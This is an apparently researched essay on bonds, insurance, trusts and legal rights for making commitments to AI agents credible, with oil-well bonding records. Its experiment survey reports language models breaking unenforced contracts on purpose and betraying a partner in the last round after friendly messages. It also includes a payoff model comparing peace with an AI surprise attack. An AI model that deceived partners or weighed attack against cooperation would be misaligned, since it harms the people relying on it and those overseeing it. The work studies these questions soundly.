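In England, the firmest arrangement is probably a termination fee backed by a standby letter of credit. The fee isn't a penalty, so there should be no excess to recover. But the supplier could falsely state that the orders had stopped, and the bank would pay whether the developer overrode the agent for safety or to switch to a cheaper source. Requiring an independent inspector's certificate would reduce the first risk. Addressing the second would require a contractual exception for safety overrides and a document proving that it applies.

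### Why insurance may not pay, and why a surety does

California, where several leading AI developers are based, restricts a developer's ability to insure itself against having to pay the supplier. Section 533 in FindLaw's *California Code, Insurance Code* provides that an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, though the insured's negligence doesn't release the insurer. The California Supreme Court's *Century-National Ins. v. Garcia* treats this as an exclusion implied by statute in every policy, so it applies even if the contract omits it.

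In *Alleged Willful Conduct Enough to Bar Coverage Under California Insurance Code*, Hasan reports a 2023 federal ruling that applied the section to a talent agency accused of intentionally interfering with contracts. The court held that such a claim necessarily alleges a wilful act, and it also refused cover for other claims inseparable from that conduct. The ruling would matter to a developer that withdrew a model to make a retailer break its contract with the supplier. It doesn't settle whether a developer that breaks its own contract has acted wilfully in the same sense, but cancelling knowing that the supplier will lose $1 million looks close to wilful.

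The exclusion has limits. Later in 2023, a California appeal court held that section 533 did not bar cover for a lawsuit by police officers who said their city had punished them for objecting to orders, according to *California Insurance Code Section 533 Does Not Necessarily Bar Coverage*. A safety override is a difficult case because the developer deliberately stops its agent to protect other people, knowing that the supplier will suffer. An insurer could plausibly refuse to pay, so a developer shouldn't assume that its policy would reduce the cost of an override.

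Where insurance is lawful, the developer has to bear more than $2.5 million of a $3 million penalty itself for the penalty to deter cancellation. The insurer can therefore cover less than a sixth of the penalty, unless it recovers the money through later premiums.

The supplier could buy the insurance instead. Section 533 excludes the insured's own wilful acts, and here someone else cancels the orders. Political risk insurance works this way for companies that invest abroad. The World Bank's Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency can insure an investor against a government's breach of contract. It pays if the investor has no court or arbitrator to turn to, can't get a decision within a reasonable time, or wins but can't enforce the decision. The agency can then pursue the government for what it paid.

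Such a policy would cover the supplier's $1 million loss, and the insurer could sue the developer in the supplier's place. An insurer that handles many claims might be better at collecting than a parts maker. But it takes over only the supplier's $1 million claim, so even knowing it would have to pay would not deter the developer.

A surety preserves more of the deterrent because it can recover its payment from the developer even after a deliberate default. It will usually examine the developer's finances first and may ask for collateral.

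Adding a surety doesn't avoid the penalty rule, because the surety usually owes no more than the developer does. In *City of Rye*, the city could not collect the $100,000 from either the builders or the surety.

### Who can sue when the promise was made to an AI

Nardo's scheme, which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, lets people the AI trusts sue for the payment it was promised. Each person publicly recommends that AIs work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the AI complies.

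The recommendation gives the developer something in exchange for its promise. Without it, a court might treat the promise as an unenforceable gift. The payment may be worth far more than the recommendation, but English courts don't review whether a bargain is fair unless there was something like fraud or duress. The penalty rule shouldn't apply either, because the developer owes the money for the AI's compliance, not as damages for a breach. The promised sum can therefore be much larger than any loss the trusted person would suffer.

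If the developer overrides the AI by retraining it halfway through the agreed term, the AI can't finish its side of the deal, so the condition for payment is never met. Common-law courts generally don't let a party rely on the failure of a condition if that party caused the failure, but the contract should still say what the developer owes after a shutdown and whether the reason matters.

The trusted person could also quietly settle a $10 million debt for $1 million. They could legally keep the money, because the promise to spend it as the AI wishes isn't enforceable. Dividing the debt among ten people would force the developer to corrupt more people, though each would have less to lose by giving in. French law offers a partial remedy when the payment is promised to someone outside the contract. Once that beneficiary accepts, the person who obtained the promise can no longer revoke it. This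 can't protect the AI directly, because the beneficiary must be a legal person, such as a charity. It could protect a toolmaker that the supplier names to receive part of a forfeited bond.

A commenter on the *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* pointed out that the AI can't easily tell whether the contracts exist, because the developer may control everything it sees. Nardo agreed and had no clever solution. An AI with free access to the internet and video calls would be harder to deceive than one that receives only filtered text, but also harder to monitor. Limiting an AI's access for safety can therefore make promises to it less believable.

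Other commenters worried that an AI that names the people it trusts could choose those it finds easiest to persuade, and that the most manipulative systems might win the best terms. Another argued against paying AIs until society can reliably detect dangerous ones, because money handed over in 2029 could help a dangerous AI do harm. Nardo favoured small early payments for harmless purposes, such as giving $100 to a charity at an AI's request, to establish a record of keeping promises. Nardo also came to think that credibility would come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping their word, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

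Redwood Research proposed a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI, and most of it would stay invested in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had cooperated. Under this arrangement, the AI has to trust the foundation more than the developer. Redwood wanted to bind the trustees by law as far as possible, but expected this to be hard and recommended choosing trustees who care about the mission.

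American trust law may offer a starting point. The Uniform Trust Code, which many states have adopted, allows a trust to serve a purpose without a human beneficiary, usually for no more than 21 years. A named person can enforce the trust, and someone independent of the trustees could take that role and oppose a quiet settlement. A court would still need a workable description of the purpose, and "whatever this AI wants" may be too vague.

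In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and bring basic lawsuits themselves, as corporations can. They start with a sale in which each side gets 3 units if both perform, 1 if neither does, and 5 if it cheats a partner who performs. Without a court, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With a court, cheating a partner who performs yields only 2, so both perform.

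The same remedy can't enforce a treaty in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no victim left to sue or court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on many small, court-enforceable trades to make peace worth more than an attack. In their illustration, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 units and each completed trade is worth 3, so peace is worth more only if there are at least 1,667 trades. If trading had more than about a 0.06 per cent chance of ending after each round, its expected value would fall below 5,000. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next year may expect too few trades for peace to be worth more than an attack.

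Contract rights would not by themselves stop the developer from shutting the AI down. They would give the AI a claim for what the developer owed it, but someone else would have to pursue that claim if the AI were no longer running. Salib and Goldstein (2024) concede in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that such rights might help AIs gain power, but argue that owning property would also give AIs something the law could take away. An AI with its own money could post its own bond, though the supplier's main worry, that the developer might override the AI, would remain.

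### When the government orders the override

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A purchasing agent that depended on one of those models would have lost access to it for 19 days.

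In French law, the developer would owe no damages for missed orders if the withdrawal counted as force majeure. The event must be beyond the developer's control, reasonably unforeseeable when it signed, and impossible to avoid by appropriate measures. A temporary interruption suspends the duty to perform unless the delay justifies ending the contract. A developer that could have placed the orders through an older model or a clerk would probably fail this test. One that signed after June 2026 would also have trouble calling a withdrawal order unforeseeable.

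American law can excuse a company from performing a contract when obeying a government order makes performance impracticable, provided the company was not at fault and had not accepted the risk. A withdrawal order could qualify, but it forbids only using a model and does not prevent buying parts. English law can end a contract if performing it becomes illegal or radically different from what was agreed, but a 19-day gap in a year of orders is unlikely to be enough.

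A developer with a legal excuse for breach may still owe a payment that doesn't depend on a breach. If a termination fee is due whenever the orders stop, the developer may owe it even when the government stopped them. A bank that has issued a standby letter of credit will pay against the right documents without asking about export controls. So the arrangements that best avoid the penalty rule can make a developer pay for an override it had no power to refuse.

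The contract can fix this by suspending the purchase orders while a binding government order lasts and barring the supplier from claiming the money during that time. It should also cover informal requests, because a developer that withdraws a model at an official's request has a weaker excuse than one that received an order, even if both faced the same danger. The exception should apply only if the developer did not seek the government order, since a company that had found a cheaper source might welcome one.

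## Experiments: how people and language models respond to deposits and breach penalties

In a laboratory game, researchers can set the stake (D), the chance of collecting it (q) and the gain from a breach (G), then test whether players behave as the size condition (qD > G) predicts.

### Deposits and promised payments between people

Jürgen Bracht and Nick Feltovich (2008) ran the experiment that most resembles a bond. They added escrow to the trust game, in which an investor hands money to a second player, the money grows, and the second player either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In their version, the second player first put a sum in escrow and would lose it if they kept the proceeds. In some sessions, one of the available sums was large enough to outweigh the gain from keeping the proceeds, and in others they were all too small. Sometimes the second player chose the sum, and sometimes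 the experimenters imposed it.

When the large sum was in escrow, investors generally invested and second players generally shared. With smaller sums, investors still put in a substantial amount, but much less, and they became more reluctant over time. It made little difference whether the second player had volunteered the deposit. These results support the size condition. They also suggest that a supplier can rely on a legally required bond about as much as on one the developer offers, and that goodwill can temporarily substitute for an adequate stake.

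James Andreoni and Hal Varian (1999) tested promised payments in a prisoner's dilemma. Before playing, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating, and the experimenters enforced the offers. The equivalent here would be the supplier paying the developer to keep ordering, whereas a bond puts the developer's own money at stake. But the arithmetic is similar, because the payment has to exceed what its recipient would gain by betraying the other player. With these offers, cooperation rose from about a quarter of choices to about half, though in theory it should have been universal. Andreoni and Varian found some evidence that players' tastes for cooperation and equal outcomes affected how they responded to the payments.

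Gary Charness, Guillaume Fréchette and Cheng-Zhong Qin (2007) found larger effects with the same kind of offer. Cooperation rose from below 20 per cent to between 40 and 70 per cent, depending on the game. In the games they chose, the payments that could support cooperation made it worthwhile only if the other player also cooperated. A player who expected betrayal was still better off betraying, as in Fligler's example of a penalty that is too small. Players cooperated most often when the two payments were equal, and more often when the payments narrowed the gap between their final earnings than when they widened it. A developer and a supplier with very unequal stakes might therefore trust each other less than the size of those stakes would suggest.

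Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt (2009) proposed deposits for groups that want to fund something together but have no authority to punish free-riders. Their paper is theoretical, not experimental. Each member pays a deposit in advance and gets it back after contributing the agreed share. If anyone refuses to pay the deposit, the others get refunds and the scheme is cancelled, so nobody risks being the only one committed.

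Suppose each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every member of a group of five. A member who withholds a $10 contribution saves $10 but loses the $4 it would have returned to them, so the deposit must exceed $6 to deter withholding. This is the size condition when the deposit is certain to be collected. The refund rule might suit AI developers who would accept a bonding scheme only if their competitors joined too.

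### Penalties too small to deter

The size condition implies that an inadequate stake is merely useless. Two studies suggest that it can make matters worse.

Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck (2001) studied contracts in which one player decides whether to enter a deal without knowing whether the other will perform. They varied the chance that a breach would be punished. Players performed reliably when enforcement was strong, fairly well when it was weak, and worst when it was medium. Bohnet and colleagues explain this by how people choose partners. With weak enforcement, people enter a deal only if they expect the other side to be honest, so honesty is profitable. With medium enforcement, they are protected well enough to deal with almost anyone, but a breach is still profitable.

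Raising a supplier's chance of collecting the bond from very low to middling could therefore backfire. The supplier might rely on the bond and stop checking the developer's record while collection is still too unlikely for the bond to protect it well.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) observed something similar outside the laboratory. They recorded how many parents collected their children late at ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels for being more than ten minutes late. A month's care cost 1,400 shekels. The number of late parents roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine several weeks later, parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

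Many parents evidently valued the extra time more than the money they were fined, so the size condition correctly predicts that the fine would fail to stop them, but it doesn't predict the increase. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents came to see the fine as the price of a service, or learned from it that nothing worse would happen to them. A developer's managers might likewise feel bound by a plain promise, but treat one with a $500,000 cancellation fee as an option to cancel for that amount.

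Bracht and Feltovich found only weak evidence of this crowding-out effect in their escrow game, so small stakes don't always do harm. A company that already calculates the value of every contract also has less goodwill to lose than a parent facing a teacher. Still, a penalty far below the developer's likely gain from breaking its promise is a poor compromise.

### Language models under contracts nobody enforces

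When nothing enforces a contract, language models often break it. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built ContractSim, a simulated supply business. In its main version, a customer pays and a caterer delivers meals in alternating turns for 11 weeks, while ingredient prices change and some stock spoils. The researchers told each model to maximise its own earnings. There was no bond and no court to award damages. Each model dealt with a program that kept its side of the contract until it detected a breach, and then stopped dealing.

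To test whether models keep contracts, separately from how well they negotiate them, Sajja and Zimmermann gave the models 180 ready-made contracts. With a cooperative partner, models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, 90 per cent, when it played the customer. As suppliers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 broke 42 per cent of its contracts and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 16 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about 6 per cent more by breaking contracts than a program that complied. Easier contracts did not reduce the breaches.

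The timing of the breaches fits the size condition. A supplier that breaches gives up its remaining payments, a stake that shrinks every week. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the customer's final payment, which falls due after the last delivery, when the customer has nothing left to lose by breaching. A deposit larger than the final payment, returned once the customer had paid, should remove the incentive to withhold it, but the experiment did not include one.

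When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent. With both messages, customers' earnings fell towards those of the complying program, and suppliers earned much less than that program did. However, a real supplier could not rely much on such an instruction, because the developer that wrote it can delete it.

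In this setting, a bond forfeited for every missed delivery would also penalise some honest suppliers for bad luck or poor planning. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of suppliers'. Even the program designed to comply failed in 2.8 per cent of its games as a supplier, because prices and spoilage sometimes made delivery impossible.

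### Deposits and automatic payments between agents

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a deposit in one of the 24 games it designed for language models. Without the deposit, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who breach get 1 each. A player who breaches alone gets 5, and its partner gets nothing. In the deposit game, each player first puts down 2 points, and a player who breaches alone forfeits its 2 points to its partner.

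The lone breacher now gets 5 − 2 = 3 points, the same as it would get by cooperating, because its 2-point stake equals its gain from breaching. If the partner breaches, a player gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by breaching. A selfish player therefore never does worse by cooperating, but if it is sure that its partner will cooperate, it has no reason to prefer either choice.

A slightly larger deposit would make a better test. With a deposit of 2.5 points, a player who breached alone would end up with 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Its partner would also get 2.5, and so would still prefer that the promise be kept. With any deposit above 3 points, the partner would prefer a breach. The useful range in this game is therefore between 2 and 3 points.

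Xie and colleagues tested 11 language models and 50 people. Their main results are averages across the deposit game and five other two-player games. GPT-5.1 scored 89 out of 100 for its behaviour and people scored 82, but we can't tell from these averages how often anyone forfeited a deposit. In another of the games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with no deposit, Kimi K2 Thinking sent friendly messages throughout and cooperated for nine rounds, then betrayed its partner in the tenth, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Like GPT-5.6 Sol's unpaid final bill, this suggests that agents most need a stake at the end of a deal.

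Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that enforced payments work. In *CoopEval*, they compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and three other games with a similar temptation. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 point by betraying, whatever the other player does. A contract that makes a lone betrayer pay the other player 1.5 points would therefore make cooperation the better choice in every case.

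The models had to write such contracts themselves. Each proposed one, the group voted, and the winning contract took effect if every player accepted it. The researchers applied the payments automatically, so collection was certain and no player could run out of money. Six models achieved 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation with no mechanism, 80 per cent with contracts, 70 per cent with a mediator that could act for the players, and 59 per cent when playing repeatedly with the same partner. They achieved only 23 to 32 per cent when given information about a new partner's past behaviour, which should worry a developer that hopes to rely on its reputation instead of a bond.

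Tewolde and colleagues also simulated competition, in which models that earned more became more common. With contracts, the models then achieved nearly all the possible gain. Without any mechanism, the little cooperation there was mostly disappeared. The models did not benefit equally from the contracts. One version of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned little more than half as much. A supplier that leaves the drafting to a weaker agent could end up with an enforceable contract on poor terms.

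Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared contracts written as code with contracts written in ordinary language. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they needed each other's chips. They could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. Across six models, players failed to honour 32 per cent of them. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for the small model Qwen3-30B.

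In one version, the players could also agree in advance on a contract that transferred chips automatically. Their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's score rose by 68 per cent, while the other's did not change significantly.

A player that no longer had a chip it owed under the contract scored zero for the whole game. This was a very heavy penalty, since a chip was worth 5 points and a good game about 70. The program automatically took the chip from any player who still had it, so the penalty applied only to players who no longer did. The experiment therefore mostly shows the benefit of making a breach impossible, and is weaker evidence on whether a penalty deters one. The zero score still gives players a reason not to spend chips they have promised, much as a bond might discourage a developer from switching off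 a tool that its agent needs.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse. A second model read the players' negotiation and decided whether the contract covered each move. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a coded one. Wyse and colleagues found that the ordinary-language contracts promised about as many chips as the coded ones, but players then offered each other fewer extra trades. They often cited their contract as a reason not to trade, even when it did not cover everything they needed. An override bond has to cover events that are harder to define than a move on a board, and a vague definition could lead a supplier to overestimate its protection.

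### Whether the supplier's agent will invest

A bond is meant to give the supplier enough confidence to buy its tooling. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, tested which contracts give a selling agent that confidence. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting a product for one buyer. The adaptation raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000 but adds no value for anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing for the product, and the seller still does better to accept than to refuse.

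The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to maximise profit, then compared their choices with those of people who had played a similar game for euros in an experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz (2011).

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | People: share of pairs that invested | Agents: share of pairs that invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price | 41.5 per cent | 0 |
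| Fixed price | The sale goes through at $15,000 | 23.4 per cent | 0 |
| Option, open to renegotiation | The buyer pays $15,000 or offers another price | 67.2 per cent | 0 |
| Option, closed to renegotiation | The buyer pays $15,000 or gets nothing | 90.9 per cent | 100 per cent |

Game theory predicts that an option the buyer can ignore is no better than having no contract. This held for the agents, whose investment was no higher with the option. Among people, however, the option raised investment by about 26 percentage points, which Hoppe and Schmitz attribute to people treating the agreed price as a reference point for what each side deserves. When Yao and colleagues separately asked new buying agents what they would pay for an adapted product worth $22,000 to them, none offered more than $1,000.

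When the seller could name the price, every seller invested without any contract, so the agents were not simply avoiding investment. Investment also hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit. The figures for people come from a separate study with real payments, so the exact gaps between people and agents mean little, but the agents' own results are very clear. Contract terms that protect people partly through their sense of fairness may give no protection between agents, so a supplier that relies on agents has a greater need for a term that actually binds.

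A simple bond would not solve this problem. Suppose the buyer forfeited $15,000 to the seller whenever it declined to pay the option price. The seller would then receive at least $15,000 whether or not it adapted the product, so it would not spend the $8,000 to adapt it. This is much like the fixed-price contract, which every buying agent refused to sign. The bond would have to depend on the seller having adapted the product, shown for instance by an inspector's certificate that the supplier had bought its tooling, but no court in this game could verify the adaptation.

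### Who can call off an agent's promise

The study most relevant to a developer's power over its agent involves no money. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) placed language models in a scripted company chat. The agent promises an employee, say Alice, to book a room or place an order once some condition is met. Later, Alice or somebody else tells the agent it no longer needs to do this. The researchers argue that only Alice, someone she has named, or someone company policy authorises can release the agent from its promise.

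Without a stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped its promise in 83 per cent of runs when a colleague of Alice's told it to and in every run when her manager did, usually without asking Alice first. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, dropped its promise in 89 and 97 per cent of runs respectively. Some smaller models made the opposite mistake of going ahead after Alice herself had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69 per cent of runs, often after acknowledging her message.

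A one-paragraph policy stating that only the requester or someone they name may cancel a promise mostly stopped the larger models from acting on cancellations from anyone else. Across direct messages and hints, the rate at which GPT-6.1 Sol dropped promises this way fell from 28 to 1 per cent. The policy did not fix the problem in the smaller models, which had lost track of what had happened to the promise. Having the agent keep a written ledger of its promises corrected this in four of the five models tested with one. A ledger would also help a developer track how much it had at stake.

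These results suggest that an agent's own loyalty to a supplier is weak by default and depends on text that the developer controls. They also suggest that strengthening that loyalty could be dangerous. Under the policy, an agent that hears from a manager should check with the person it made the promise to. This is sensible when the promise is about a meeting room, but a purchasing agent that is breaking into shipping companies' computers should not wait for the supplier's permission to stop. Any such policy needs an exception for the developer's stop orders, and the developer could again use that exception as a pretext for breaking its promise.

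### Testing the override itself

In all these experiments, the player who might break a promise was either the one who had made it or an agent responding to a message. No company had to decide whether to override its own agent, and no outsider suffered if the agent kept its promise. The results are evidence about whether stakes deter breaches in general, but not about whether a bond would stop a developer from cancelling for profit, or whether it would also stop the same developer from shutting down a dangerous agent.

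A laboratory experiment could test both. Teams of three would play the developer, with one person responsible for profit, one for safety and one for the final decision. A language model would act as their purchasing agent and promise a series of orders to another participant, the supplier. The supplier would then decide whether to spend 10 tokens on tooling. In some rounds, the team would then learn of a cheaper source that would save it 20 tokens. In others, it would learn that the agent will do 80 tokens of harm to a group of bystanders, and that the team would bear 20 of the 80. The bystanders should be participants who lose real money.

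The supplier would see only that the orders had stopped. The team would lose its whole stake if it admitted an override, and would lose it 80 per cent of the time if it hid the reason. The table shows what a team would do if it cared only about its own tokens.

| Stake | When a cheaper source appears | When the agent is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | Overrides and gains 20 | Overrides and avoids a loss of 20 |
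| 15 tokens | Overrides, because it expects to lose only 12 | Overrides, because the stake is less than 20 |
| 30 tokens | Keeps the promise, because it expects to lose 24 | Leaves the agent running |
| 30 tokens, returned if a panel finds real danger | Keeps the promise, unless it expects the panel to believe a false alarm more than a third of the time | Overrides at an average cost of 3, if the panel recognises 90 per cent of dangers |

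Comparing the first two rows would test Gneezy and Rustichini's result. If teams cancelled for profit more often with 15 tokens at stake than with none, they would be treating the stake as a price. The 30-token stake would test both the size condition and how much it reduces safety. Many teams would probably stop a dangerous agent even at a loss, and counting them would be useful because the theory so far barely accounts for conscience. Other participants could serve as the panel that judges the teams' explanations, which would give a first estimate of how often a pretext succeeds.

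Some rounds should replace the certain harm with a warning that grows more serious over time. The researchers could then measure how much longer teams wait when they have a bond to lose. In another condition, the supplier could pay to trigger a false warning, and any forfeited bond would go either to the supplier or to a charity.

If a bond cut the share of teams that cancelled for profit from 60 to 30 per cent, about 42 teams in each condition would usually be enough to detect it. The four conditions in the table would then need roughly 500 people in the developer's role. Detecting a smaller change, from 30 to 20 per cent, would take nearly 300 teams in each condition.

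Language models could also play the developer, at far lower cost. But ContractSim suggests that their choices would depend heavily on their instructions, so researchers should test them with ordinary company guidelines as well as with orders to maximise profit. Models would be a poor substitute for the people who run an AI company's incident response, because those people have careers and colleagues to think about. Running the same rounds with a few dozen of them might teach us more about a real override than running them with a much larger group of students.

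## Field records: what posted bonds and compensation duties have done elsewhere

Oil companies, mining companies and governments have faced choices that no laboratory game has tested, where large sums were at stake and outsiders were exposed to the harm. In 2002, Texas began requiring all its oil and gas producers to post bonds, and their records show how posting money in advance changed their conduct. Investment treaties can require a government to compensate foreign investors when it changes its rules, so they provide evidence on whether a duty to pay discourages protective action.

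### Texas makes every oil producer post a bond

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator has to seal, or "plug," it. An unplugged well can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Plugging brings in no income, and a small company can escape the cost by going bankrupt, leaving the state with an "orphan" well. Such companies are judgment proof in Shavell's sense.

A Texas law of June 2001 extended the requirement to post a bond or other security from some oil and gas producers to all of them. From March 2002, each company had to comply when its annual licence next came up for renewal. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose their deadlines. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used these staggered deadlines to compare small companies that already had bonds with others still waiting for theirs. Boomhower also compared Texas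 with Louisiana as a check against national trends.

In Texas, an operator needs a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more, according to Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*.

Many small companies left the industry when the rule took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* puts the exit rate at about 9 per cent in the year before the rule and 15 per cent in the year after. Among the smallest fifth of companies, it rose from 16.5 to 28.3 per cent, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7 per cent. The comparison with Louisiana gives a similar overall effect, an increase of 7.5 percentage points. Companies in the smallest fifth had annual revenue of less than about $27,000, so a $25,000 cash deposit would have taken most of it.

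The environmental record improved as well.

| Outcome in Texas | Change after the bond rule |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, left by companies that exited | Down 65 per cent |
| The same, for the smallest 80 per cent of companies | Down 76 per cent |
| Violations of water-protection rules, per lease | Down about 24 per cent |
| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when compared with Louisiana |

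The evidence on orphan wells is the most convincing, because they became less common when departing companies first had bonds to lose. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones. This is what one would expect if large companies already had enough assets to lose. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because they cover the whole state, as Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to companies.

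These results are better than one would expect from the size condition (qD > G) alone. Boomhower estimates that Texas spent an average of $14,300 to plug an orphan well and clean up its site. If operators faced similar costs, one with a single well would have lost more by forfeiting a $25,000 bond than by plugging the well. One with ten wells would have had to spend $143,000 to plug them, so it could still have saved money by abandoning them all and forfeiting the bond.

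Sureties and insurers probably explain part of the difference. They based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record. The drillers with the worst records left the market, and others transferred their wells. Among the smallest 60 per cent of companies, 15.6 per cent of leases changed operator during the year the rule came in, compared with 9 per cent in the surrounding years. The bond therefore worked partly by changing who ran the wells. A surety might similarly refuse to back a developer with a history of opportunistic overrides. But it can price a bond for an oil well by looking at thousands of other wells, and it has no comparable record for AI agents.

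The Texas bond also differs from an override bond in what it rewards. Plugging a well protects outsiders, so a bigger bond gives the operator a stronger reason to do the safe thing. A bigger override bond can discourage a developer from overriding its agent even when that is the safe thing to do. Boomhower's findings are good evidence that money posted beforehand changes conduct, but they can't show how large an override bond can safely be.

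### Bonds worth a fraction of the clean-up cost

Wells on federal land were backed by much less bond money. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds worth an average of $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. By GAO's analysis, 84 per cent of the bonds linked to wells were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. The bureau identified 89 new orphan wells in less than two years.

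Cleaning up a well costs $71,000 on average, according to the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). An operator that forfeits a $2,122 bond to avoid that bill saves almost $69,000. It may lose future leases too, but that matters little to a company that is closing down. GAO's *Oil and Gas* review of tribal land found that companies there may also be unable or unwilling to clean up, even though they lose the bond.

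Most bonds were set at the legal minimum, and regulators had not raised the minimums since the 1950s and 1960s, although consumer prices rose about eightfold between 1960 and 2018. The minimums also did not vary with the depth or number of wells covered. An operator could cover all its federal wells in the country with a single $150,000 bond. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, at $671 each. Each extra well increased the clean-up bill without increasing the amount the operator stood to lose, which is the weakness of backing many promises with one bond.

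In 2024, the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single oil and gas lease, and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of an operator's leases in one state. It also abolished nationwide bonds. At $71,000 a well, the new single-lease minimum would pay to clean up two wells, and the statewide minimum seven. The bureau later gave operators until 22 June 2027 to meet the statewide minimum, as it announced in *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*.

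The Bureau of Land Management may never enforce the higher bond amounts. Its *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would restore the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000. The bureau also asked whether to bring back nationwide bonds, and took comments until 24 August.

The bureau argues that large bonds tie up capital and that small operators struggle to get them, because sureties ask for collateral and high premiums. It accepts that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. Its answer is to review each bond at least every five years and demand more from risky operators, including full cover from any operator that has left more than half its wells idle. These reviews are stricter than its earlier ones. But the bureau already had the power to demand larger bonds in the years GAO studied, and most bonds stayed at the minimum.

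The timing of the costs helps explain why governments accept such small sums. *Environmental Repair in the Energy Transition*, a law review article, describes a bargain in which operators profit from damaging land today and promise expensive repairs later. The officials who set a bond want the drilling now, and they will have left office by the time the well runs dry. Congress has since set aside $4.7 billion for orphan wells, a small fraction of the $151.3 billion that leaving the clean-up to government would cost, according to the states' own data reported in ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*.

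A supplier negotiating its own bond has a better reason to ask for enough, because it will bear the loss. A regulator setting a standard bond for AI agents would be more like the bureau, especially if it also wanted to attract AI companies.

The bureau handles metal mines better than oil wells, because its staff re-estimate clean-up costs every two or three years and collect more money if those costs have risen, according to GAO. Reviews that infrequent would be too slow for an override bond if the developer's gain from overriding were growing by 10 per cent a month. Reviews also need records, and GAO recommended that the Forest Service create a central record of estimated clean-up costs so that it could compare them with the bonds it held. Suppliers that share one bond would need a similar record.

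To make bonds cheaper, Wyoming has set up a pool that holds $45 million from existing industry fees and helps oil and gas operators meet bonding rules without tying up their own capital, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* (2026). A similar pool could also keep small AI developers in the market. But an operator that abandons a well risks the pool's money instead of its own, so the pool has to choose its members carefully or recover the money from them afterwards.

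### Corporate guarantees and wells sold to weaker owners

Some regulators accepted a company's own promise in place of a deposit, which coal companies call self-bonding. In 2018, GAO urged the federal government to stop allowing it, citing bankruptcies and falling demand for coal, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding* (2018). At the time, regulators held about $10.2 billion in coal clean-up assurances of all kinds. Texas Observer's *Mine Games* reports that Texas pushed the coal company Luminant into replacing its guarantee with $1.1 billion of collateral, but was still letting four other companies self-bond two years later.

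GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005), quoted in a comment letter from the Idaho Conservation League (2019), found that some companies guaranteeing the clean-up of metal mines in Nevada had gone bankrupt and could not pay the full cost. At three of the mines, an operator had relied on corporate guarantees worth $4.2 million. The Bureau of Land Management's Nevada office held about $200 million of such guarantees and considered them ineffective at limiting the government's losses.

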